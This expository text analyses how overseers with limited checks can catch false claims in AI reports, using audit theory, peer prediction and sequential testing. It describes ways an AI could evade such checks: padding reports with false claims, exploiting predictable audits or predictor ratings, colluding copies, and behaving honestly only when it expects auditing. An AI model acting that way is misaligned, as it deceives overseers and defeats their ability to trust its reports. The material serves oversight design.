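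The method works for any number of skills, as long as the payoff adds up across them, and the employer doesn't need to know how skills are distributed among candidates. In a yes-or-no version, suppose an AI has 990 true claims and gets one point for each claim the overseer believes. The AI could add ten false claims to make 1,000. The overseer checks one claim at random and gives no credit if that claim is false. The padded report has a 99% chance of earning 1,000 points, so it earns 990 on average, the same as the AI would earn without the false claims.

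Whether this works depends on how the facts combine in the speaker's payoff. A payoff is submodular if a good fact adds no more when the other facts are good than when they are bad, as with skills that can replace each other. It is supermodular if a good fact adds at least as much when the others are good, as with skills that are useful only together. For two facts a₁ and a₂, if a payoff of zero goes to a speaker with neither, the listener can learn everything exactly when

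V(a₁, a₂) ≤ V(a₁, 0) + V(0, a₂) for all a₁ and a₂,

where V is the payoff from being believed.

Suppose either skill alone is worth 10, both together are worth 15, and the employer can test only one. Someone with one skill who claims both gets 15 if the employer tests the skill they have and nothing otherwise. If the employer tests each skill half the time, lying yields 7.5 on average and honesty yields 10. Now suppose either skill alone is worth 4 and both together are still worth 15. To deter lying, the employer would have to test each skill at least 11/15 of the time, so that a liar passes at most 4/15 of the time and gets no more than 4 on average. The employer can't do this, because the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

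An AI that wants a yes to its whole report is usually in the second position. If the overseer accepts only flawless reports, 999 true claims don't help the AI without the thousandth. Carroll and Egorov's method also stops working when points are added up but the total must reach a cutoff. For example, a candidate with 5 points in math and 1 in coding has a total of 6, so they would miss a cutoff of 8 if they were honest. If they claim 5 in both, they have a 50% chance of being tested in math, and the result would suggest a total of 10. The method is therefore more promising for training, where developers can give credit for each claim, than for a single decision to accept or reject.

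Random checking also depends on giving the speaker zero credit after a failed check. Suppose the payoff is the larger of two numbers, and a speaker with (1, 1) claims (1, 2). If the listener checks each number half the time and still believes whatever it verifies, the speaker gets 2 when the listener checks the first number and at least 1 when it checks the second. Lying therefore averages at least 1.5, compared with 1 for telling the truth. Always checking the number that the speaker says is larger removes this incentive to lie. Carroll and Egorov prove that every submodular payoff has a checking rule that works even when the listener has to believe what it sees.

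### Letting the speaker recommend what to check

*Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025, revised March 2026) drops the assumption that the listener can commit to a rule. In its model, a seller knows which of a product's attributes are good, and a buyer can check one attribute before deciding whether to buy at a fixed price. The buyer does whatever seems best at each point.

The seller can still influence the buyer by naming the product's best k attributes without saying which of them are good. The buyer checks one of these at random and buys if it is good. Neither side gains by changing its behavior unless the price is too low or too high. If the price is too low, the buyer buys even after a bad result. If it is too high, the buyer prefers to check an attribute the seller left out, because a good result there would mean all the named ones are good too.

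In one of their examples, a product has four attributes, and the number of good ones is equally likely to be anything from zero to four. The product is worth one unit per good attribute. At a price of 1.5, the buyer wants to buy if at least two attributes are good. The table follows from their formulas.

| Seller names | Chance of a sale | Buyer's mistakes | Highest price at which this works |
|---|---|---|---|
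| Best one | 80% | 20% | 1.67 |
| Best two | 70% | 10% | 2.00 |
| Best three | 60% | 13% | 2.33 |
| None | 50% | 20% | 3.00 |

When the seller recommends two attributes, it sells more often and the buyer makes half as many mistakes as with no recommendation. When it recommends only one, it sells even more often, but the buyer makes no fewer mistakes than by checking at random. All four outcomes are possible at this price, and the theory doesn't determine which one the players will reach. An overseer should therefore ask an AI for several claims it would stake the report on, not just its strongest one. At prices above 2.33, no message can help the seller.

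Ball and Gao also prove a limit that holds however the overseer consults the speaker. With one check, a speaker with j − 1 good attributes gets a yes at least (j − 1)/j times as often as one with j, because it can copy the better speaker's message and the check will often miss the difference. With ten checks, the same argument gives a factor of (j − 10)/j. Averaged over which claim is false, a report with one false claim in 1,000 passes at least 99% as often as a flawless one. Ten random checks already achieve that rate, so without a penalty for lying or an opponent to point out the error, nothing the speaker says can help the overseer catch a single false claim more often.

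### Does the listener have to commit?

Committing to a rule can't hurt a listener who chooses the rule well, since the listener could always commit to what it would have done without one. Glazer and Rubinstein found that in their problem it doesn't help either. In the two-number example, suppose the speaker shows its higher number, t. The other number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and t, so the chance that the two add up to at least 1 is (2t − 1)/t for t above 1/2. This is more than half exactly when t is above 2/3, so a listener deciding on the spot would use the same bar as one who had committed to a rule.

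Ben-Porath and colleagues show more generally that commitment has no value if, under the best rule, the listener does equally well whichever best response the speaker chooses. This condition holds when there are only two verdicts and the speaker always strictly prefers a yes, because all the speaker's best responses then give the same chance of a yes. *The (No) Value of Commitment* (Hancart, 2025) proves a broader version. If the speaker has finitely many options, commitment has no value as long as small changes to the best rule never cause a sudden jump in how well the listener can do.

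A third verdict can make commitment valuable. In an example adapted from Glazer and Rubinstein's 2006 paper, an AI submits software that is fit for general use with probability 40% and fit only for restricted use with probability 60%. If the software is fit only for restricted use, the AI can choose to prove it. The AI prefers general approval to restricted approval, and restricted approval to rejection. The overseer gains 1 from the right approval, loses 1 from the wrong one and gets 0 from a rejection.

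If the overseer commits to rejecting software that comes without proof of its limits, the AI will reveal the limits whenever they exist, and the overseer will average 0.6. But this means rejecting good software. An overseer who couldn't commit would approve software without that proof for general use, so the AI would hide the limits of restricted software, and the overseer would average only 0.2.

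Commitment also matters when each check uses resources. If a rule makes everyone tell the truth, the listener expects every check to pass, so it has no reason to run one after hearing the claim. Speakers who foresee this will lie. Carroll and Egorov's version with reported ratios avoids the problem if each check uses few enough resources, because the listener doesn't know the total until it runs a check.

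Even when commitment has no value in theory, it can keep the overseer from depending on exactly how the AI behaves. In another example from the 2006 paper, a television producer wants a guest with firm views. Of the candidates, 20% are hawks, 20% are doves, 30% can pretend to be either and 30% have nothing to say. The best rule is to invite anyone who sounds like a hawk or a dove. If the pretenders split evenly between the two, a candidate who sounds like a dove is genuine with probability 4/7, and the producer is willing to follow the rule. If all the pretenders pose as doves, that probability falls to 40% and the producer would rather reject every apparent dove. An overseer can commit to a checking rule by writing it into software before the AI submits its report.

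### How far the assumptions hold

The bar of 2/3 is best only if the two numbers are independent and evenly distributed. Suppose instead that a high score on one test always comes with a low score on the other, so that the two add up to just under 1. Every speaker then deserves a no, but two-thirds of them can show a number of at least 2/3. If the overseer asked for both numbers and checked one at random, at most half of the speakers who deserve a no would get through. That limit holds however the numbers are distributed, so random checks of a complete claim are safer when the overseer doesn't know how the facts are related.

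Ball and Gao allow facts to be correlated but treat them as interchangeable. In a real report, a claim with a linked source and a claim from a laboratory differ in how likely they are to be true and how much they matter, so the buyer's reasoning about recommended and unrecommended attributes would not hold without changes.

The facts are also fixed in these models, but an AI that writes a report has often chosen which experiments to run. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a company manager who cares about the current share price and can sometimes prove how a project turned out. One project is worth 4 for certain, and another is worth 6 or 0 with equal probability. If investors expect the safe project, the manager gains by secretly choosing the risky one, showing the result if it is 6 and staying silent if it is 0. Across problems of this type, the expected value of the manager's choice can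 fall to almost half the best available. An AI that decides what evidence to show may likewise prefer experiments with a small chance of an impressive result.

Every rule works less well when checks can be wrong. If each check in the three-fact example is wrong with probability h, the random rule rejects deserving speakers and accepts those with no true facts, each with probability h. It still accepts speakers with one true fact half the time. Its share of mistakes is therefore (1.5 + 5h)/8, which is 25% when h is 10%, up from 19% with perfect checks. With specialists as accurate as those in Huang and colleagues' test, it would be 43%, compared with 50% for rejecting everyone.

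Errors are even more damaging when the listener infers many facts from one. If 1,000 quantities each make up a thousandth of the total, Carroll and Egorov's listener measures one and multiplies it by 1,000, which also multiplies any measurement error by 1,000. They report that the listener can still learn almost everything if the error is small enough, but only by using rules that infer the other facts from the measured value rather than rules that treat every mismatch as a lie.

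## Random audits backed by rewards and penalties

A random audit is a spot check that lets the overseer lower the AI's reward as well as withhold approval, so it can deter lies as well as find them. An overseer who can only withhold approval can do little to discourage a single lie among 1,000 claims.

### How often the overseer has to check

Suppose an AI gains g from a lie that nobody catches, compared with telling the truth, and loses F if an audit exposes the lie. If the overseer audits the claim with probability p, lying gains the AI (1 − p)g − pF on average. Honesty pays at least as well when this is zero or less, which means

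p ≥ g / (g + F).

If an AI loses nine times as much from a caught lie as it gains from an uncaught one, auditing a random 10% of its claims is enough to remove the incentive to lie. On average, one lie in ten would be caught, and that loss would cancel the gains from the other nine.

If an audit exposes a lie only with probability d, the overseer needs an audit rate of p ≥ g / (d(g + F)). With d at 60% and the same penalty, the required rate rises from 10% to about 17%. If d is below g / (g + F), even auditing every claim won't deter lying.

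If ten of 1,000 claims are checked at random, each claim has a 1% chance of an audit, so the penalty has to be at least 99 times the gain to deter a single lie. A much smaller penalty works when the argument is robust, meaning that the AI needs many false claims to reach a false conclusion. If it needs 50, ten checks catch at least one of them about 40% of the time, and a penalty of 1.5 times the gain is enough.

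### Audits in the economics of contracts

Economists call this problem costly state verification. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied contracts in which one side knows its own income and the other can learn it only through a costly audit. One example is a contract that entitles an investor to part of a firm's profits.

Townsend first considered contracts that fix in advance which reports trigger an audit. Under his assumptions, the best contract resembles ordinary debt. The firm owes a fixed amount and is audited whenever it reports that it can't pay, but not otherwise.

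He then showed that random audits can do better. Suppose a firm earns 100 in a good year and owes 60, but owes only 10 after a bad year. If it reports a good year honestly, it keeps 40. If it falsely reports a bad year, it keeps 90 without an audit and loses everything with one. The firm therefore gains 50 from an undetected lie and loses 40 if caught, so auditing 50/90 of bad-year reports, or about 56%, is enough to deter lying if the firm cares only about its average income. A firm that dislikes risk needs even fewer audits. Auditing every bad-year report would use more resources without making the firm more honest.

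Townsend also noted that if a penalty can hurt the liar without limit, the audit rate can be as close to zero as the overseer likes, though not exactly zero, because then nothing would discourage lying. In the example, the firm can lose only what it has, and this limit keeps the audit rate high.

In *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, Mookherjee and Png (1989) extended the case for random audits to a wide range of tax and insurance problems. They also found that the best policy rewards taxpayers whom an audit shows to be truthful. If a claim that passes an audit earns a bonus B, the required audit rate falls to g / (g + F + B). A bonus of 9g with no penalty works as well as a penalty of 9g with no bonus, so an overseer who can't impose large penalties can use bonuses instead.

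### Paying graders for occasional matches

An overseer may also need checks to make someone do the work. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, studied students who grade each other's essays while a teaching assistant regrades a few. A student can read an essay carefully or, with almost no effort, grade it by features such as length and formatting.

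In the simplest scheme, students earn points for matching the assistant on checked essays and a fixed number of points on the rest. Suppose half the essays are good, the assistant is always right and a match earns 10 points. A careful student is right 90% of the time and spends effort worth 1 point on each essay. A student who grades by formatting, which is unrelated to quality here, matches half the time. Careful grading then earns 10 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 4 extra points on each checked essay, so it is worth the effort if the assistant checks at least 25% of essays. This holds whatever the other students do. An earlier study cited by Gao and colleagues found that such a system worked well over three years of a large class.

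Rewarding students for agreeing with each other, as well as for passing checks, can increase the number of checks needed, even though the aim is to reduce it. Methods that reward agreement are called peer prediction. They can make honest grading an equilibrium, in which no student gains by changing strategy alone, but grading by formatting can also be an equilibrium, and students often prefer it. Suppose a student now earns 10 points for agreeing with a classmate on each unchecked essay. If everyone grades by formatting, they always agree. If everyone grades carefully, two students agree only 82% of the time and both have to make the effort. To make careful grading more rewarding for the class than grading by formatting, the assistant has to check at least 48% of essays, nearly twice as many as before.

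When peer prediction gives students points for agreeing on the wrong thing, extra checks have to outweigh those points. Gao and colleagues proved that if students share a signal they can all observe with little effort, adding peer prediction never lowers the required checking rate. Their result covers all the methods they knew of that work without advance knowledge of how signals are distributed.

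The danger is probably greater when AIs check one another, because copies of the same model can easily pick up on the same superficial features, such as a confident tone or a plausible-looking citation. Rewarding them for agreement could make them worse at reporting errors, even without any attempt to deceive.

### When agreement can replace checks

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) view peer prediction more favorably in *Spot Check Equivalence*. They measure a method by its spot-check equivalence, the share of tasks an overseer would have to check against ground truth to motivate the same effort for the same total payment. A method with a value of 0.6 motivates people as well as checking 60% of tasks would, without using any ground truth.

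In a simulation, 50 workers each labeled 50 of 500 tasks, with five workers per task. At an effort level of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, two methods that reward simple agreement did better than checking 60% of tasks. Some more elaborate methods did slightly worse than checking 50%. All of these methods were much less effective when the workers made little effort, because each worker was then compared with noisy labels.

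Xu and colleagues disagree with Gao and colleagues partly because they pay people differently. Gao and colleagues fixed the size of the payments and added them up task by task, while Xu and colleagues used tournaments, which pay according to rank. Xu and colleagues point out that larger payments would also reduce the number of checks needed in the simpler scheme. If a match with the teaching assistant earned 100 points instead of 10, checking 2.5% of essays would be enough.

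The more important difference for AI is that Gao and colleagues assumed lazy graders all see the same misleading signal, while lazy workers in the simulation guessed independently and so rarely agreed by accident. The simulation also assumed that all workers honestly reported what they saw. An overseer can therefore rely on agreement in place of checks only to the extent that the AIs make different mistakes and don't coordinate.

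*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, by Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), applies peer prediction to language models with no ground-truth checks. A small model, called the expert, estimates how likely one AI's answer is, first without seeing another AI's answer and then after reading it. The second AI's score is

log Pr(first answer | second answer) − log Pr(first answer).

If reading the second answer raises the probability of the first from 20% to 60%, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. The idea is that an AI that understands a problem can help predict both correct answers and common mistakes, while an AI that doesn't understand it is less useful for predicting the answers of an AI that does.

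In their training experiment, four copies of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model answered questions from a set of about 37,000, and one copy was told to deceive. The expert had 135 million parameters. The researchers first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Training it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring one in each pair then restored most of the lost accuracy. Asking the expert to rate the answers directly worked less well, as did using a seven-billion-parameter judge. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

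The result is encouraging for questions that nobody can check, but three of the four copies had no instructions to deceive. The proof covers an AI that deceives alone, and Qiu and colleagues say that collusion needs further research. Their model also assumes that each AI's only private information is its own answer, so it doesn't account for the easily obtained shared signals that made earlier methods fail. If all the AIs give the same wrong answer, the score has no disagreement to detect. An overseer should therefore save some ground-truth checks for answers on which all the AIs agree.

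### Checking some reports more often than others

Fixed audit rates can waste checks when one answer is much more common than another. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, let the rate depend on the grade a student reports. In their scheme, a student earns a reward only if the teaching assistant checks the grade and agrees with it.

In one of their examples, 80% of assignments are good, students and assistants judge correctly 90% of the time, and the reward is worth 25 times the effort of grading. A lazy student who always reports "good" matches the assistant 74% of the time, and a careful one matches 82% of the time. Because careful work raises the chance of a match by only eight percentage points, a fixed audit rate has to be 50% to make that work worthwhile.

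When the chance of a check depends on the report, the best rule checks about 10% of "good" reports and 29% of "bad" ones. A lazy student who always says "good" is rarely checked, and so rarely earns anything. One who always says "bad" is checked more often, but the assistant usually disagrees. With three students per assignment, the assistant has to grade 18% of assignments instead of 50%. With ten students, this rises to 23%, because at least one of them is more likely to report "bad".

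The rule sometimes requires the overseer to ignore a check it has already made. If the assistant grades an assignment because one student called it bad, the overseer can't always use that grade to reward a student who called it good. Doing so would increase the reward for lazy "good" reports, and the assistant would have to do more grading overall to keep students honest. The savings depend on how common each grade is, and they disappear if students are equally likely to see either grade.

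The same approach could suit an AI that reviews code and can say "no bug" without looking. The overseer would reward mostly confirmed bug reports and check fewer of the rest. This suits an AI that is tempted to skip work, but if the AI instead wants a particular answer accepted, the overseer should check the reports that favor that answer. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies people who each want as large an allowance as possible from an overseer who can audit only a fixed number of them. In the best policy, the overseer picks people to audit at random from those who report needs above a cutoff.

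### What audits do to people

Field experiments suggest that people respond to audits roughly as the theory predicts. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied over 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Some villages learned that the chance of a government audit had risen from 4% to 100%. Independent engineers then estimated what each road should have cost, and Olken compared their estimates with the villages' official accounts. The announcement reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, more than enough to justify the cost of the audits. Encouraging villagers to monitor the projects themselves had little effect on average.

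The experiment shows that a large increase in audits can reduce theft, but it didn't test the low rates that an overseer with ten checks would have to use. Evidence from Denmark is more relevant because it compares different stated audit rates. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010), tax authorities thoroughly audited a random half of a sample of over 40,000 taxpayers and did not audit the other half. The next year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. The letters led people to report more income, and letters stating a higher audit probability had a larger effect. People who had been audited also self-reported more income afterward.

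Kleven and colleagues found that tax evasion depended almost entirely on what the authorities could verify. Taxpayers evaded tax on 0.3% of the income that employers, banks or other third parties also reported, compared with 37% of the income that only the taxpayer reported. In an AI's research report, claims with linked sources resemble income reported by third parties, and claims based on unpublished laboratory results resemble income reported only by the taxpayer.

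### Turning penalties into training rewards

A developer can't fine an AI but can give a caught lie a low reward in training, so the reward scale limits F. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, an unexposed lie earns 1, a caught lie earns 0 and an honest "I don't know" earns r. Compared with saying "I don't know", lying gains 1 − r if the lie goes unexposed and loses r if it is caught, so the audit rate has to be at least 1 − r to remove the incentive to lie. With an audit rate of 10%, "I don't know" has to earn at least 0.9, and with a rate of 1%, at least 0.99.

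This leaves little reward for finding the right answer. True and false answers look the same to the overseer unless it checks them, so their average rewards can differ by at most the audit rate, p. If lying earns no more than "I don't know", a correct answer can therefore earn at most p more than "I don't know". At a 1% audit rate, an AI that solves a hard problem gains at most 0.01 over one that says "I don't know". A bonus for passing audits doesn't remove this limit. Multiplying every reward by 100 doesn't either, because the gain from lying grows by the same factor.

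The AI also has to learn that lying lowers its expected reward. Danish taxpayers could read the audit rate in a letter, but an AI in training learns mostly from the rewards it receives. If it tells 100 lies and the overseer audits each with probability 1%, it has a 37% chance of never being caught. In that case, training reinforces every lie, however large the penalty. At a 10% audit rate, the chance of never being caught falls to about 0.003%. Low audit rates with severe penalties might work in a very long training run, but they seem a poor choice for a short one.

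Audits also have to be unpredictable, so the deterrence condition must hold for each kind of claim the AI can tell apart. For example, the overseer has to repeat some of the week-long laboratory experiments or make the penalty for lying about them much larger. Similarly, an AI that can tell training from real use may behave honestly only while it expects audits.

### Honest mistakes

An audit exposes a false claim but not the reason for it, so an honest mistake and a deliberate lie get the same penalty. This affects which uncertain claims an AI will make. Suppose the AI gains g whenever the overseer accepts a claim, whether true or false, and nothing if it stays silent. If it believes the claim is true with probability c, making it pays on average when

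c ≥ 1 − g / (p(g + F)).

With a penalty of nine times the gain, the thresholds are as follows.

| Audit rate | Lowest confidence at which a claim pays |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 100% | 90% |

The minimum audit rate from the deterrence condition therefore only discourages claims that the AI is certain are false. At that rate, the AI still gains on average from making a claim that has a 5% chance of being true. A higher rate discourages guessing but also suppresses some true claims that the AI isn't sure about. Letting the AI state its confidence could reduce this loss if the penalty depended on that confidence, so that a wrong claim made with 60% confidence drew a smaller penalty than one made with 99%.

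Mistakes by the overseer make deterrence harder too. If an audit wrongly fails a true claim with probability h, honesty also carries a risk, and the required audit rate becomes

p ≥ g / (d(g + F) − hF).

Suppose the auditors judge 60.8% of claims correctly, as the specialists did in Huang and colleagues' test, and are as likely to pass a false claim as to fail a true one. If F is 9g, the overseer has to audit about 39% of claims. If the auditors still caught 60.8% of false claims but never failed a true one, auditing about 16% would be enough.

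### Training an AI to ask for oversight

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) trained AI models in a setting where oversight has a cost, though their method differs from random audits. At each step, an AI chooses to act on its own or ask, and an overseer chooses to trust it or step in. The overseer can change the action only if the AI has asked.

In a simple grid world, the original AI took a short route through lava. When it asked the overseer and the overseer stepped in, the overseer picked a random action that avoided immediate danger, without knowing the AI's goal. After training, the AI asked near the lava, acted alone elsewhere, and reached its goal without entering the lava. The researchers also trained two 30-billion-parameter language models, one as the AI and one as the overseer, on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The pair learned to concentrate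 oversight on risky steps, and safety violations fell.

These results suggest that an AI can learn where a check would be useful, but they provide little evidence about whether audits deter lies. Overman and Bayati designed the rewards so that the AI and the overseer had largely the same interests, and an AI that wanted to hide something could choose not to ask. To test deterrence, researchers could reward an AI for undetected lies, vary the audit rate across training runs and measure whether lying drops when the rate passes g / (g + F).

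## Statistics: choosing checks adaptively and deciding when to stop

Random audits spread checks evenly over claims that look alike. An overseer who can guess with little effort which claims are doubtful can aim checks at those. If the overseer also sees each result before making the next check, they can stop once the evidence is strong enough. Statisticians have methods for both, but an AI trying to get its report accepted can exploit either one if the overseer applies it carelessly.

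### Checking where it could change the verdict

A language model can rate all 1,000 claims in a report for far less than the price of one laboratory experiment. Its ratings are too unreliable to replace ground truth, but the overseer can use them to decide where to look. In active verification, a cheap predictor scores each claim by how doubtful it is and how much the conclusion depends on it, and the overseer checks the claims most likely to change the verdict.

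Suppose claim A has a 30% chance of being false, but a false A would have only a 1% chance of overturning the recommendation. Claim B has a 3% chance of being false, and a false B would overturn the recommendation half the time. Checking B is five times as likely to change the recommendation (1.5% against 0.3%), even though B is much less likely to be false. But if B takes ten times as long to check, checking A is the better use of time.

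Huang and colleagues selected claims for their specialists in a similar way, sampling 40 per report by importance and risk of error. A sample like this is good for finding serious errors but gives a biased estimate of the report's overall error rate. If two of the ten most doubtful claims are false, it doesn't follow that 20% of all the claims are.

### Correcting for unequal chances

The overseer can remove the distortion by recording each claim's chance of being checked and weighting the results to match. Suppose the predictor marks 100 of the 1,000 claims as doubtful, and the overseer randomly picks five of these and five of the other 900 to check. A doubtful claim has a 1 in 20 chance of being checked, so each false one found counts as 20 false claims. Any other claim has a 1 in 180 chance, so each false one found counts as 180.

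If one doubtful claim fails and the other nine checks pass, the estimate is 20 false claims. Without the correction, the estimate would be 100, because one check in ten failed. The corrected estimate is right on average. For example, if 20 doubtful claims and nine others are false, the overseer finds an average of one false claim among the doubtful claims and 0.05 among the others. Weighting these averages by 20 and 180 gives 20 × 1 + 180 × 0.05 = 29, which is the true total.

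Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine this correction with the predictor's own guesses. For claim i, let f_i be the predictor's guess, y_i the truth (1 if the claim is false, 0 if it is true) and π_i the chance of a check. The estimated number of false claims is

(sum of f_i over all claims) + (sum of (y_i − f_i) / π_i over the checked claims).

The first sum uses the predictions as if they were all correct, and the second corrects for their errors. The estimate is right on average however bad the predictor is, and a good predictor makes it less noisy. When every claim has the same chance of being checked, the formula reduces to an earlier method, prediction-powered inference.

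The estimate is most precise when each π_i is proportional to the expected size of the predictor's error. If the predictor gives a claim an accurate probability p of being false, the typical error is √(p(1 − p)). A claim at 50% should therefore be about five times as likely to be checked as a claim at 1%. If some claims count for more in the total, the overseer multiplies each π_i by the claim's weight. Zrnic and Candès tested the method on opinion surveys, census data and protein research, and found that it could match the accuracy of classical methods with over 80% fewer labels.

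An overseer with ten checks can't expect as much, because the method's confidence intervals rely on large samples. In the example above, a single failed check can move the estimate by 180 claims. The method is better suited to a developer who checks hundreds of claims across many reports to learn how often an AI makes mistakes.

### Why some checks must stay random

Aimed checks can do worse than random ones if the predictor is wrong about where its mistakes are. If the predictor gives a false claim a 1 in 10,000 chance of being checked, the overseer will almost certainly miss it, and if the overseer does check it, it will count as 10,000 false claims. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, showed the problem with survey data on approval of a presidential candidate. When they trained the predictor on too little data, using its uncertainty to choose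 whom to interview gave less accurate results than choosing people at random. They therefore estimate how good the uncertainty scores are and blend aimed with random sampling accordingly. With enough data, the blend is never worse than either one alone.

If the AI is untrusted, the overseer must choose some checks at random, because the AI may learn which kinds of claims the predictor rates as reliable and write its false claims that way. If all ten checks follow the predictor's ratings, the overseer could then have no chance of catching any of 50 false claims. If five of the ten are reserved for random claims, the chance of catching at least one is about 23%, compared with 40% if all ten were random. A fooled predictor can then waste no more than the other five checks. An overseer who also wants to deter lies has to reach the necessary audit rate with the random checks alone.

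### Cheap checks first, costly ones when needed

*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a stream of AI answers or reasoning steps. A verifier that uses few resources scores each one between 0 and 1. The overseer then accepts the answer or step, rejects it, or runs a more resource-intensive check, whose result counts as ground truth.

If the score is an accurate probability of being correct, the best policy has two thresholds. Suppose a check carries a loss of 1, a wrong acceptance 20 and a wrong rejection 5. At score w, accepting without a check has an expected loss of 20(1 − w), and rejecting has an expected loss of 5w. The overseer should therefore accept above 0.95, reject below 0.20 and check in between. To save checks, the scores must also often fall outside that middle range. If a verifier gave every answer a score of 0.7 and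 70% of the answers were correct, its scores would be accurate, but the overseer would have to check every answer.

In practice, the verifier's scores are rarely accurate probabilities, so their algorithm adjusts the thresholds as results come in. It occasionally runs a ground-truth check at random on an answer with a very high or low score, and gives that result extra weight to compensate for how rare such checks are. Without these random checks, the verifier could begin to score every answer too high, and the overseer would accept them all without getting any result that showed the problem.

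They tested the algorithm on small Sudoku puzzles, with an AI proposing one digit at a time. When every digit got a ground-truth check, the AI solved 44.2% of puzzles and used 5.32 checks per puzzle. With the algorithm, it solved 43.1% using 2.87 checks, and with the verifier alone it solved 33.6%. The algorithm saved fewer checks on the hardest problems from a mathematics benchmark, where the verifier's scores were less decisive. There the AI solved 60% of problems with two checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8 checks when everything was checked.

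The algorithm's guarantee requires no assumptions about the AI or the verifier that scores its answers, but it takes effect slowly. With random checks on 10% of confidently scored answers, it takes about 37,000 wrong answers before the formula ensures, with 95% confidence, that the share of wrong answers accepted is within five percentage points of the target. In the experiments, error rates settled near their targets much sooner. The guarantee also covers only the average over all answers, so the accepted wrong answers could all concern the most important kind of claim.

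Other recent work studies where in an AI's reasoning to use a limited number of checks. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) treats calls to the verifier as the main resource to conserve and concentrates them on intermediate steps, where the reasoning could branch in many directions. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) compares verification with letting the model reason for longer at the start. Selective verification was the best of the tested ways to repair finished answers to mathematics problems, but longer initial reasoning used computing power more efficiently. This result is useful for reducing honest mistakes, but longer reasoning doesn't make an untrusted AI more honest.

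### When enough checks have passed

Zhang and colleagues give a stopping rule for an overseer who questions a single AI about one claim. The overseer starts with an evidence value of 1. Each time the claim passes a check, the overseer divides the value by the highest chance a false claim had of passing that check. The overseer accepts the claim once the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerable risk of accepting a false claim, and rejects it if a check fails or the budget runs out first.

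Suppose a false claim passes each check at most half the time. Every pass then doubles the evidence value. If δ is 5%, the overseer needs a value of at least 20 to accept the claim. Four passes give 16 and five give 32, so the overseer accepts after five.

The rule works because the evidence value behaves like a gambler's money in a game that is fair at best. If the claim is false, the value doubles no more than half the time and otherwise drops to zero, so it can't grow on average. A gambler who starts such a game with $1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, however they decide when to stop. So the risk of accepting a false claim is at most 5%, even if the overseer chooses each question after hearing the last answer and the AI adapts its answers. A significance test designed for a fixed number of checks loses its guarantee if the overseer looks at the results along the way and stops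 when they seem favorable.

Extra checks also cause some true claims to be rejected, because the overseer makes a mistake or the AI explains them poorly. The results below assume that a true claim passes each check 98% of the time, independently of the other checks.

| Checks that must all pass | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 98% |
| 3 | 13% | 94% |
| 5 | 3% | 90% |
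| 6 | 2% | 89% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 82% |

An overseer who wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones has to use exactly five checks. If people make more mistakes, there may be no number of checks that meets both limits. Suppose the overseer carries out each check correctly only 90% of the time and, in the worst case, every mistake lets a false claim pass. A false claim's chance of passing each check then rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%, and the overseer needs six checks to stay within the 5% limit. If every mistake also makes a true claim fail, only 53% of true claims pass all six, which is below the required 90%.

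Rejecting a claim at its first failure can reject a true claim because of the overseer's own mistake. Classical sequential tests make this less likely, because a failure reduces the evidence without erasing it. With the rates in the table, a pass can multiply the value by 0.98/0.5 = 1.96 and a failure by 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and the 5% limit still holds. A claim that fails once can then still be accepted with ten passes in total. If the overseer allows up to 11 checks, this rule accepts about 98.6% of true claims instead of 90%, and most of them still need only five checks.

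The probability that a claim is true depends on both the evidence value and how plausible the claim was beforehand. After five passes at the rates in the table, an overseer who started at 50% should be about 97% confident, but one who started at 10% should be only 76% confident. Bańka and Chudziak show that if accepting something reliable gains V and accepting something unreliable loses L, the overseer should accept when confidence is at least L / (V + L). If the loss is four times the gain, this threshold is 80%, so five passes would justify acceptance by the overseer who started at 50% but not by the one who started at 10%.

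All of this depends on knowing how often a false claim would pass. A persuasive answer to a follow-up question isn't evidence for a claim if the AI could have defended a false claim just as persuasively. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the overseer ask any questions but reserve a fixed share of rounds for random checks, which have a known chance of exposing an error and which the AI can't tell apart from the other questions.

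Random checks of single items can still be very weak evidence. For a conference schedule with 100 requirements, an organizer who does each check correctly 90% of the time needs 332 passed checks to reduce the risk to 5%. If only a fifth of the rounds are random, the number rises to 1,663. Checking all 100 requirements once would take far less work.

### Several small checks or one large one

Given the same total effort, an overseer can sometimes learn more from several partial checks than from one complete check. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an AI that multiplies two 20 × 20 matrices (tables of numbers), A and B, and claims that the result is C. The overseer can repeat the whole multiplication, which would expose any error if done perfectly. But in their model, a person with a calculating tool gets it right 93.8% of the time, so a wrong result could go undetected 6.2% of the time,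 above a target of 5%.

The alternative is a shortcut that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. The overseer picks a random list t of 20 zeros and ones, multiplies B by t, multiplies the result by A, and compares this with C times t. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results differ at least half the time. Each comparison is much simpler than the full multiplication, so the overseer is less likely to make a mistake. With five comparisons, each given a fifth of the effort, the overseer accepts a wrong C at most 3.3% of the time and a correct C at least 91.1% of the time.

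Small checks work better here because their probabilities of missing an error are multiplied together, so five mediocre checks can miss fewer errors than one good one. But a true claim has to pass every check, and each check gets less effort, so the small checks have to be much easier as well as shorter. In the example, four checks would accept too many wrong results, and six would reject too many correct ones.

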